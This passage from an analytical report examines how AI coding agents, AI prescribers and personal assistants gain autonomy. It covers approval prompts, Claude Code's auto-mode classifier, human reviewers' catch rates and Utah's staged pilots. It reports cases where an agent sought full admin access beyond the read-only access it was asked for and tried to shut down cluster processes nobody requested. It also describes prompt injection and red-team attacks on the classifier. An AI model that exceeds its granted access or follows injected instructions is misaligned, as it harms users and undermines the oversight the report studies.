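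This inference is fairly weak. People take time to try a new model and learn what it can do, so improvements in capability could also produce a smooth rise. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because its user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the figure depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what, and the earlier rise may have had similar causes.

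Anthropic also compares the length of the turns with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was nearly five hours, far longer than the longest turns in Claude Code. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the time horizon measures a person's working time and turn length measures how long the agent runs. For example, an agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes.

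A second difficulty is that few people want to delegate work to an agent that fails half the time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work, so that its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is

*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its time horizon. The longest task that it completes with probability *q* is then *h* × log₂(1/*q*). For a horizon of five hours, this gives:

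| Success rate the user wants | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

A user who needs the agent to be right 99% of the time would therefore be sensible to leave only very short tasks unchecked. Ordinary caution partly explains why people let an agent do less than it sometimes can.

The best evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models were improving during those months, so the figures fit equally well with autonomy keeping pace with capability.

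A direct test would give agents more autonomy for a randomly chosen group of users, then compare the work done and the damage caused with those of other users. Without such a test, an overhang seems plausible for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. The February study suggests that there are many such tasks. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If software could reliably identify those actions, a person would need to review only one action in 125.

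### How auto mode works

Auto mode is meant to do something similar without involving a person. Before Claude Code runs a command or uses another tool, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews the action. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

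The classifier is never supposed to approve some kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions.

Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. When someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, it tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the actions in both cases, and by Anthropic's account, no one had asked for anything harmful in either.

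The arrangement resembles the limits that trading firms place on their software, but a trading limit is usually a simple number. A $3 million order clearly exceeds a $2 million cap. Whether deleting a folder is destructive depends on what is in it and whether there is a copy, so the classifier has to assess the context and will sometimes get it wrong.

Switching to auto mode gives the agent more autonomy if the user had been reading every prompt, but less if they had been using bypass mode, because a classifier now checks the agent's commands. Auto mode also ignores the very broad rules that users wrote to avoid prompts, since those rules would let commands skip the classifier.

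OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has moved in a similar direction. The first version of its command-line tool, from April 2025, also asked before editing files or running commands unless the user chose otherwise. By July 2026 Codex offered an "Auto-review" mode, comparable to auto mode, and a "Full Access" mode, comparable to Claude Code's bypass mode.

Both companies have a commercial reason to reduce prompts, because an agent that keeps waiting for its user gets less done. Anthropic says that users who adopted auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, although this may be because keen users adopt it first. The number of agents also makes manual approval harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than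 one before June. At that ratio, researchers would each have to watch about three agents at once, and do nothing else, to supervise all the work.

### People against the automated check

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. Part of that gap must be because people have preferences about plans, whereas few have strong feelings about a command that lists files. Still, the gap suggests that users engage more when a request is infrequent and concerns something they care about.

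To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

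The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic's figures also allow us to work out how the two overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both auto mode and a human tester would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If their mistakes were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught only six. The commands that auto mode missed are apparently hard for people to catch as well.

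The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Automation complacency would explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw theirs late might have been less careful to begin with.

Chance can't explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but there are other reasons to doubt that it would be this large in ordinary use:

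- Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that won.
- The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Someone looking after a company's live database would presumably read more carefully.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. A person's advantage is more likely to appear in ambiguous cases, such as knowing that a particular database is the only copy.
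- Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the blocks were false alarms.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

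These users were at least doing their own work, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had a slightly higher rate of serious harm overall.

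Even so, auto mode is probably safer than what most users were doing. Human review would be safer only if the testers were several times worse at it than ordinary users, and many users had already stopped reviewing commands. But auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A check with this miss rate would let a dangerous action through about every three months. A company with 1,000 such agents would have about 11 a day.

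Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) themselves. People caught few dangerous commands, but reading one important change carefully is a different job from answering the 50th approval prompt of the afternoon. An automated check that handles routine actions could leave people with more attention for the important changes.

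The evidence is also specific to Claude Code, as the company acknowledges, although the October change extended auto mode to most of Anthropic's other apps. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before they release it and restore an earlier version if it goes wrong, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. The safety record from coding may therefore not carry over to other kinds of work, just as a self-driving car's record in one city may not carry over to another.

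### How reliable the agents are

Approval prompts and automated checks mainly guard against harmful actions and don't establish whether an agent will do its job properly. An agent could fail at half its tasks without ever running a dangerous command. It can also complete its tasks and still take harmful actions, as the agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 showed. Success rates on whole tasks are therefore mostly useful for deciding how much of the finished work a person needs to check.

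METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, which means the chance of failure at each step falls roughly tenfold if steps fail independently.

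The trend seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a one-week horizon into about two days or more than two weeks.

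Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

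METR has mostly used tasks that software can mark automatically, and AI developers can train models heavily on such tasks. METR's update added some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design can be competent without being useful. Either way, models have improved at judgement but remain weaker at it than at coding.

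Companies' records of their own work show much shorter horizons. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI reported in September that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

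Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with METR's trend at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates that METR's method would have given the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing each company's figure with an estimate for the same model reduces the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The estimates for METR's tasks are extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

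Part of it may come from requests that no agent could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. Such requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon on a company's own work is two hours, the simple formula above gives an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes. But if 15% of the requests are impossible or hopelessly unclear, and so fail however short they are, an agent with the same 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes.

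So the short internal horizons don't mean that agents can rarely do an hour's work. But the reason for the failures hardly matters to a user deciding whether to check the result, because if one result in five is wrong and the user can't tell which, they have to check all five.

Epoch AI, a research group, tried to measure this kind of usefulness by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in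 that test met the employee standard on any task.

An average of 82% can be less useful than it sounds, because a report can meet most of a marking scheme and still have a few serious flaws that a person has to find and fix. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it harder to extend automated checks from dangerous commands to the quality of the work, because the reviewer would probably be a model with similar preferences.

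## AI prescribers and personal assistants

Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe medicine, even though a patient can't undo taking the wrong drug the way a programmer can usually undo a coding agent's mistake. The state uses staged permission, in which a system gains autonomy in steps and must provide a stated amount of evidence for each one. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, widely released personal assistants that can act online on a user's behalf, and left each user to decide what to connect.

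### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's first prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026, covers only renewals. The health technology company Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Its AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids.

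State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed the state to waive some rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a prescription network for more recent prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if the answers fit clinical guidelines and otherwise refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

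Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both apply the figure of 250 to each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine groups, so the first phase may require 2,250 or more advance reviews. Counting by group gives better evidence, since a system that handles cholesterol drugs well could still mishandle blood thinners.

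### How often physicians agreed

Before the pilot, Doctronic gave the state a comparison of its AI with physicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the comparison helped inform the state's decision. But the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

The pilot's first five months provide more direct evidence. Converted to shares of all cases, the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* are as follows.

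| AI's decision | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | 66% | 6%, wanting more information |
| Refer to a physician (28%) | 19% | 9%, finding the AI too cautious |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. In 6% of cases, the AI would have renewed a drug when the physician first wanted something else, such as a lab result. These cases matter more for safety than those where the AI was too cautious, because excess caution mostly wastes the patient's time.

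Doctronic prefers to quote 97%, the share of the AI's proposed renewals that at least one physician thought appropriate. A second physician seems to have reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned one in 20, both would have approved only about 86% of all the proposed renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

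Evidence is accumulating slowly, and after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic cites data that Doctronic gave the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

Doctronic says it can tune the system to refer fewer cases. If the AI renewed every prescription that physicians thought it had referred unnecessarily, it would renew about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The extra renewals would be borderline cases, whereas its record so far comes from cases it found clearer. Michelle Mello, a health law researcher at Stanford, warns of this sort of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it first received.

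### Errors, stopping and liability

Aviation's ETOPS rules set a maximum engine shutdown rate for each length of diversion. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. In effect, an error under the agreement is a decision that a physician disagrees with, or a harm that Doctronic hears about and must report to the state.

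No set number of errors stops the pilot either. The state or Doctronic can end it at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void. In its application form for such pilots, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the state does ask companies for benchmarks for each phase and a procedure for going back a phase if results worsen.

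In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a working group with the board. At about that time, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

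Patients harmed by the AI can still sue Doctronic, whose malpractice insurance explicitly covers the system. Doctronic must also cover the state's losses from any claims. In return, the state will not discipline physicians simply for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. Mello, however, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. One difficulty may be that the contract preserves patients' existing rights without settling what standard of care a court should apply to an AI with no medical licence.

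Utah's later agreement with another company, Nolla Health, is firmer on liability. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes.

### Acne treatments in stages

Since October 2026, Nolla's AI has issued first prescriptions, which is harder than renewing a drug that a clinician has already chosen. Utah compensated by limiting the pilot to adults whose acne isn't severe and to preapproved topical treatments. The AI chooses among these treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

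*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how physician review loosens in three stages. The last column of the table below uses the rule of three.

| Patients | Physician's role | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
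| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These bounds assume that the physician notices every error. If physicians noticed only half, the bounds would double to 6% and 1.2%.

A clean record is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96%, we would expect four disagreements among the first 100 patients, and the chance of none would be under 2%. Somebody has to decide which disagreements are serious enough to keep the system from getting more autonomy.

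Once physicians check only a sample, they could easily miss a decline in quality. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong. Physicians who read a random tenth of the prescriptions would find no errors in about 60% of months.

Even a complete review could miss some harms:

- **Missing information.** A physician who relies on what the AI collected may miss the same thing that the AI missed. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of Doctronic's pilot.
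- **Late reactions.** A patient may react badly weeks after the review, stop the treatment and tell nobody.
- **Small groups.** If 50 of the 500 patients have a skin tone on which the AI reads photographs less well, a clean record among them rules out only error rates above about 6%.
- **Missed appointments.** A doctor treating acne might notice a suspicious mole, which a count of wrong acne prescriptions would not include.

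One point in the AI's favour is that it often isn't replacing a careful appointment. Doctronic argues that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that people who struggle to get a renewal may go without their medicine. Agreement rates also don't measure the benefit of helping those people get their renewals. Three months into Doctronic's pilot, however, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

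Utah can also waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The state is considering about 40 more proposals. One model in slides from the state would treat a medical AI rather like a new doctor, with a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

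### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. A Dot can keep working on a task after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

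Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses.

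Dots compete with Muse, Meta's personal agent, and Forlini presents their wider release as part of that contest.

Approval prompts may work better for shopping than for coding. Claude Code's users were much more likely to reject a plan than a permission prompt, and a request to spend $300 is probably more like a plan.

But requiring approval for purchases protects only the user's money. An agent with access to email could send a private document to a stranger without buying anything. This could happen through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If Dots have their own email addresses, strangers may be able to write to them directly.

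Approval also affects who bears a loss. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, but a user who approved a purchase will struggle to argue that it was unauthorised. The user may still be able to return the goods for a refund, but a refund would not make up for a leaked document. To recover anything for a leak, the user would probably have to show that the developer had been careless.

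At first the main restriction on Dots was price, since individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI tested Dots with some $20-a-month subscribers in November and opened them to all such subscribers on 2 December, nine weeks after the launch. The early subscribers served as a trial group, but OpenAI said that more efficient models had made the wider release possible and did not cite a measured error rate as a reason.

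Users don't make every choice themselves, either. OpenAI has turned Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, so a company that doesn't want them has to opt out.

### Small trials and wide releases

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. A fault that affects 1% of users would affect about one of Nolla's first 100 patients, and a physician would have a chance to catch it first. In a personal assistant with 10 million users, the same fault would affect 100,000 people.

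A wide release is much better at exposing rare faults. A fault that affects one person in a million would reach about ten of those 10 million users, but would almost certainly not appear among 500 patients. The larger number of users helps only if somebody recognises and counts the failures. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports and pass on any complaints or adverse outcomes it learns of. But a person whose assistant sends an embarrassing email may tell no one, and the company may have no way of knowing the email was a mistake.

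Users could set their own stages of access by connecting the assistant to their calendar first, then their email and finally a payment method. But they would have to check its work themselves at each stage, and they have little reason to keep checking when the assistant is convenient.

The amount of caution is poorly matched to the possible harm. An acne cream will rarely hurt anyone as badly as an assistant that misuses someone's email, passwords and credit card. Utah could impose stages because prescribing without a licence is illegal, so Doctronic and Nolla had to ask for an exemption. People need no licence to send an email or buy a television, and OpenAI and Meta did not need one to sell software that does these things for them.

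## What prompted each expansion, and how long it took

Google and Waymo supervised their cars for eight years before running one with nobody at the wheel, whereas OpenAI opened Dots to every $20-a-month subscriber nine weeks after launch. The table compares these cases with the others. "Unsupervised" here means nobody approves or watches each action as it happens, although remote staff or an automated check may still help.

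| System | Supervised use began | First unsupervised use | Wide unsupervised use | What prompted the step | What limited it | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2017 | From about 2023 | Inattentive drivers in 2013, then internal safety reviews | Slow collection of evidence | Closed freeway lanes, 2026 (freeways only) |
| Tesla | 2015 | January 2026 | Not yet | Probably competition and promises to buyers | Small service areas; California's data rules | Nothing yet |
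| Mercedes Drive Pilot | – | Late 2023 in the US | Never | Mercedes accepted some liability | Low speeds, few roads | Weak demand, by 2026 |
| Large airliners | By the 1930s | Never | Never | Fog (automatic landing); cost (smaller crews) | The cost of a crash | 737 MAX grounding, 2019–20 |
| Trading programs | 1976 | By the 1980s | By about 2010 | Speed and lower costs | Automated limits | Short trading halts |
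| Claude Code | February 2025 | 2025, if users turned prompts off | August 2026 | Users approving without reading | High-stakes changes | Nothing yet |
| Utah's AI prescribers | January 2026 | None reported | Not yet | The state waived its rules | Physicians' reviews | Nothing yet |
| Dots | – | September 2026 | December 2026 | Competition | Computing power; approval of purchases | Nothing yet |

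Except for Drive Pilot, which lacked buyers, the reversals followed particular incidents and mostly took days. The expansions are harder to explain.

### Five possible triggers

Only aviation's ETOPS rules clearly tie each expansion to a failure rate falling below a set level. They allow longer diversions for fleets whose engines shut down less often. Waymo opened its driverless service with far too few driverless miles to establish a crash rate, and OpenAI widened access to Dots without citing an error rate. Anthropic published measurements a week before it changed Claude Code's default, but these compared an automated check with human reviewers and did not include a level of reliability for the agent to reach.

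The failure of the human supervisor explains more. Google gave up on supervised driving because its employees stopped watching the road. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for building the automated check: people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. But inattention can also lead to more supervision. Tesla responded with extra warnings, and Uber put a second person back in each car after the death in Tempe. Even Google first cancelled a product and then waited four years to run a car with nobody at the wheel. A failing supervisor seems to speed up autonomy only when something else is ready to do the supervisor's job, as it was at Anthropic in 2026 but not at Google in 2013.

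Competition and labour cost explain the expansion of autonomy in trading better than in the other cases, because a firm whose staff approved each trade would have lost money to faster rivals. They may also have sped up the expansion for coding agents. Anthropic released a preview of auto mode on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). About a month later, OpenAI gave Codex a similar feature, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted environment (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). The two companies could be copying each other or just dealing with the same nuisance. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless governments regulate them well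 enough.

Airliners are evidence against the labour-cost explanation. Large ones still fly with two pilots, even though removing one would save money and manufacturers want to offer that option. Labour cost also explains the timing poorly, since a taxi driver's wages were already worth saving in 2009.

The evidence that liability prompts expansions is weaker. Mercedes made its acceptance of liability part of the case for Drive Pilot, but few people bought the system. Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default without mentioning liability. Utah required Nolla to remain liable for harm, which suggests that liability is more often a condition imposed on an expansion than a reason for it.

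A regulator's permission determined when some steps could happen. The Trident was not cleared to land in very thick fog until seven years after its first automatic landing with passengers, and Utah's prescribers could not start until the state waived its rules. But Mercedes had permission to sell Drive Pilot in California and sold very few, while Anthropic and OpenAI needed no permission. Regulators have been more decisive in stopping deployments, as they were with Cruise.

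Companies nearly always have a reason to reduce supervision, and regulators can sometimes stop them. Neither fact is much help in predicting when a particular user or company will stop checking, which depends partly on how much the checking achieves for the time and effort it takes.

### When checking stops being worth it

Suppose that a person can review an agent's action before it happens. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *s* the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing the action saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average, so it pays when

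*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* = 1/10,000, *L* = $5,000 and *c* = 5 cents, the pay for about five seconds of work at $36 an hour. For *s*, we can use the testers' results from Anthropic's study, which were 13.6% overall and about 5% late in long sessions. A review is worth 6.8 cents at 13.6%, a little more than it costs, but only 2.5 cents at 5%, half of what it costs.

A more reliable agent lowers *p*, and probably lowers *s* too by making people complacent. A browser game gives a rough idea of how well people catch threats when threats are common. Players had limited time to approve or deny each of a coding agent's commands, about 34% of which were threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that in 409,000 decisions the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a session,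 caught a far smaller share. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the players knew they were looking for threats and the commands were different, but we would expect people to catch a smaller share of threats when threats are rare.

The next table combines the two effects. All the values of *p* are invented, and so is the 40%.

| Chance the action is harmful | Chance the reviewer catches it | Value of one review |
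|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | $2.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 6.8 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.25 cents |

Each tenfold improvement in the agent divides the value of a review by nearly 30. If a review costs 5 cents, two such improvements take the user from having an excellent reason to check everything to having no reason to check anything. When the value of a review is already close to its cost, a much smaller improvement is enough. If a review is worth 6.8 cents, an agent that became only 27% less likely to do harm would bring that value below 5 cents, even if the reviewer stayed just as alert.

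A single user can therefore stop supervising quite abruptly. Across many users the change is more gradual, because they have different things to lose. Anthropic reported that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written a rule to skip some prompts was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. When a company changes the default, though, it moves many of the remaining users at once.

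The formula leaves out false alarms, so it understates the burden of review. Players of the browser game blocked a harmless command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. The formula also assumes that the user who bears the burden of review would bear the whole loss. If an agent leaks customers' data, the customers bear some of it, so the user may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile for everyone combined.

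A very large *L* can justify supervision even when failures are extremely rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second pilot costs $300 per flight hour and a crash costs $2 billion. The second pilot is worth paying for if their presence prevents more than one crash in every 6.7 million flight hours. By the rule of three, airlines would need about 20 million hours of single-pilot flights without a crash to show that such flights crash less often than that. They can't collect that record while regulators require two pilots.

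An automated check can also make a person's review redundant, even if the agent doesn't improve. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Once the check is running, a person's effective *s* is therefore 6/1,053, or about 0.6%. With the same *p* and *L*, their review is worth about 0.3 cents.

The automated check can make a person's review unnecessary much sooner. With *s* at 13.6% and no check, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than one in 13,600 of the agent's actions are harmful. The check raises that threshold to about one in 570, so the user is better off not reviewing even if the agent is roughly 24 times as error-prone, provided that the check performs as well on real work as it did in the study.

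Developers can also improve an automated check for every user, which is hard to do with human attention. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find weaknesses in auto mode. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

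### The march of nines

How soon supervision stops being worthwhile depends partly on how fast *p* falls. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why driverless cars had taken so long. Karpathy described a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

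Karpathy had learned to distrust demonstrations because of a 2013 ride in one of Google's cars. The car drove him around Palo Alto for about 30 minutes without a mistake, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent, according to Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*. If the ride covered 15 miles, it ruled out only failure rates above about one every five miles.

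Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same argument about coding agents. Developers who take *N* years to reach 90% reliability tend to assume that the last 10% will take another *N*/10 years. But going from 90% to 99% means cutting failures tenfold, and Gorman expects that to be as hard as reaching 90% was.

This sounds pessimistic, but equal work for each nine still means exponential improvement. If each nine takes *T* months, and the failure rate starts at *f*₀, then after *t* months it is

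*f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*T*)

Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies that *T* was between 20 and 30 months. METR's trend in task length implies that *T* is roughly 12 months for agents, if steps fail independently and other work resembles METR's tasks. So agents may be becoming more reliable about twice as fast as Tesla's system did.

Equal work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and it could be wrong in either direction. Finding rarer failures takes much more driving, and Waymo did that driving by growing. Its driverless mileage rose from 74,000 in September 2020 to 271 million in June 2026, increasing tenfold about every 19 months.

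A company can also get by with less improvement in reliability if it chooses easier work. In June 2025, Electrek estimated that Tesla's system went a few hundred miles between critical interventions by the driver and would need to go tens of thousands to operate without a driver. Electrek thought this roughly hundredfold improvement would take a few years at best. Seven months later, Tesla gave its first rides without an employee aboard by limiting the cars to a small part of Austin.

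### Do agents need as many nines?

Patel put several objections to Karpathy, attributing two of them to other people. One was that most mistakes do less harm than a car crash. Human drivers make a serious mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and few people would require a coding agent to go seven years without one.

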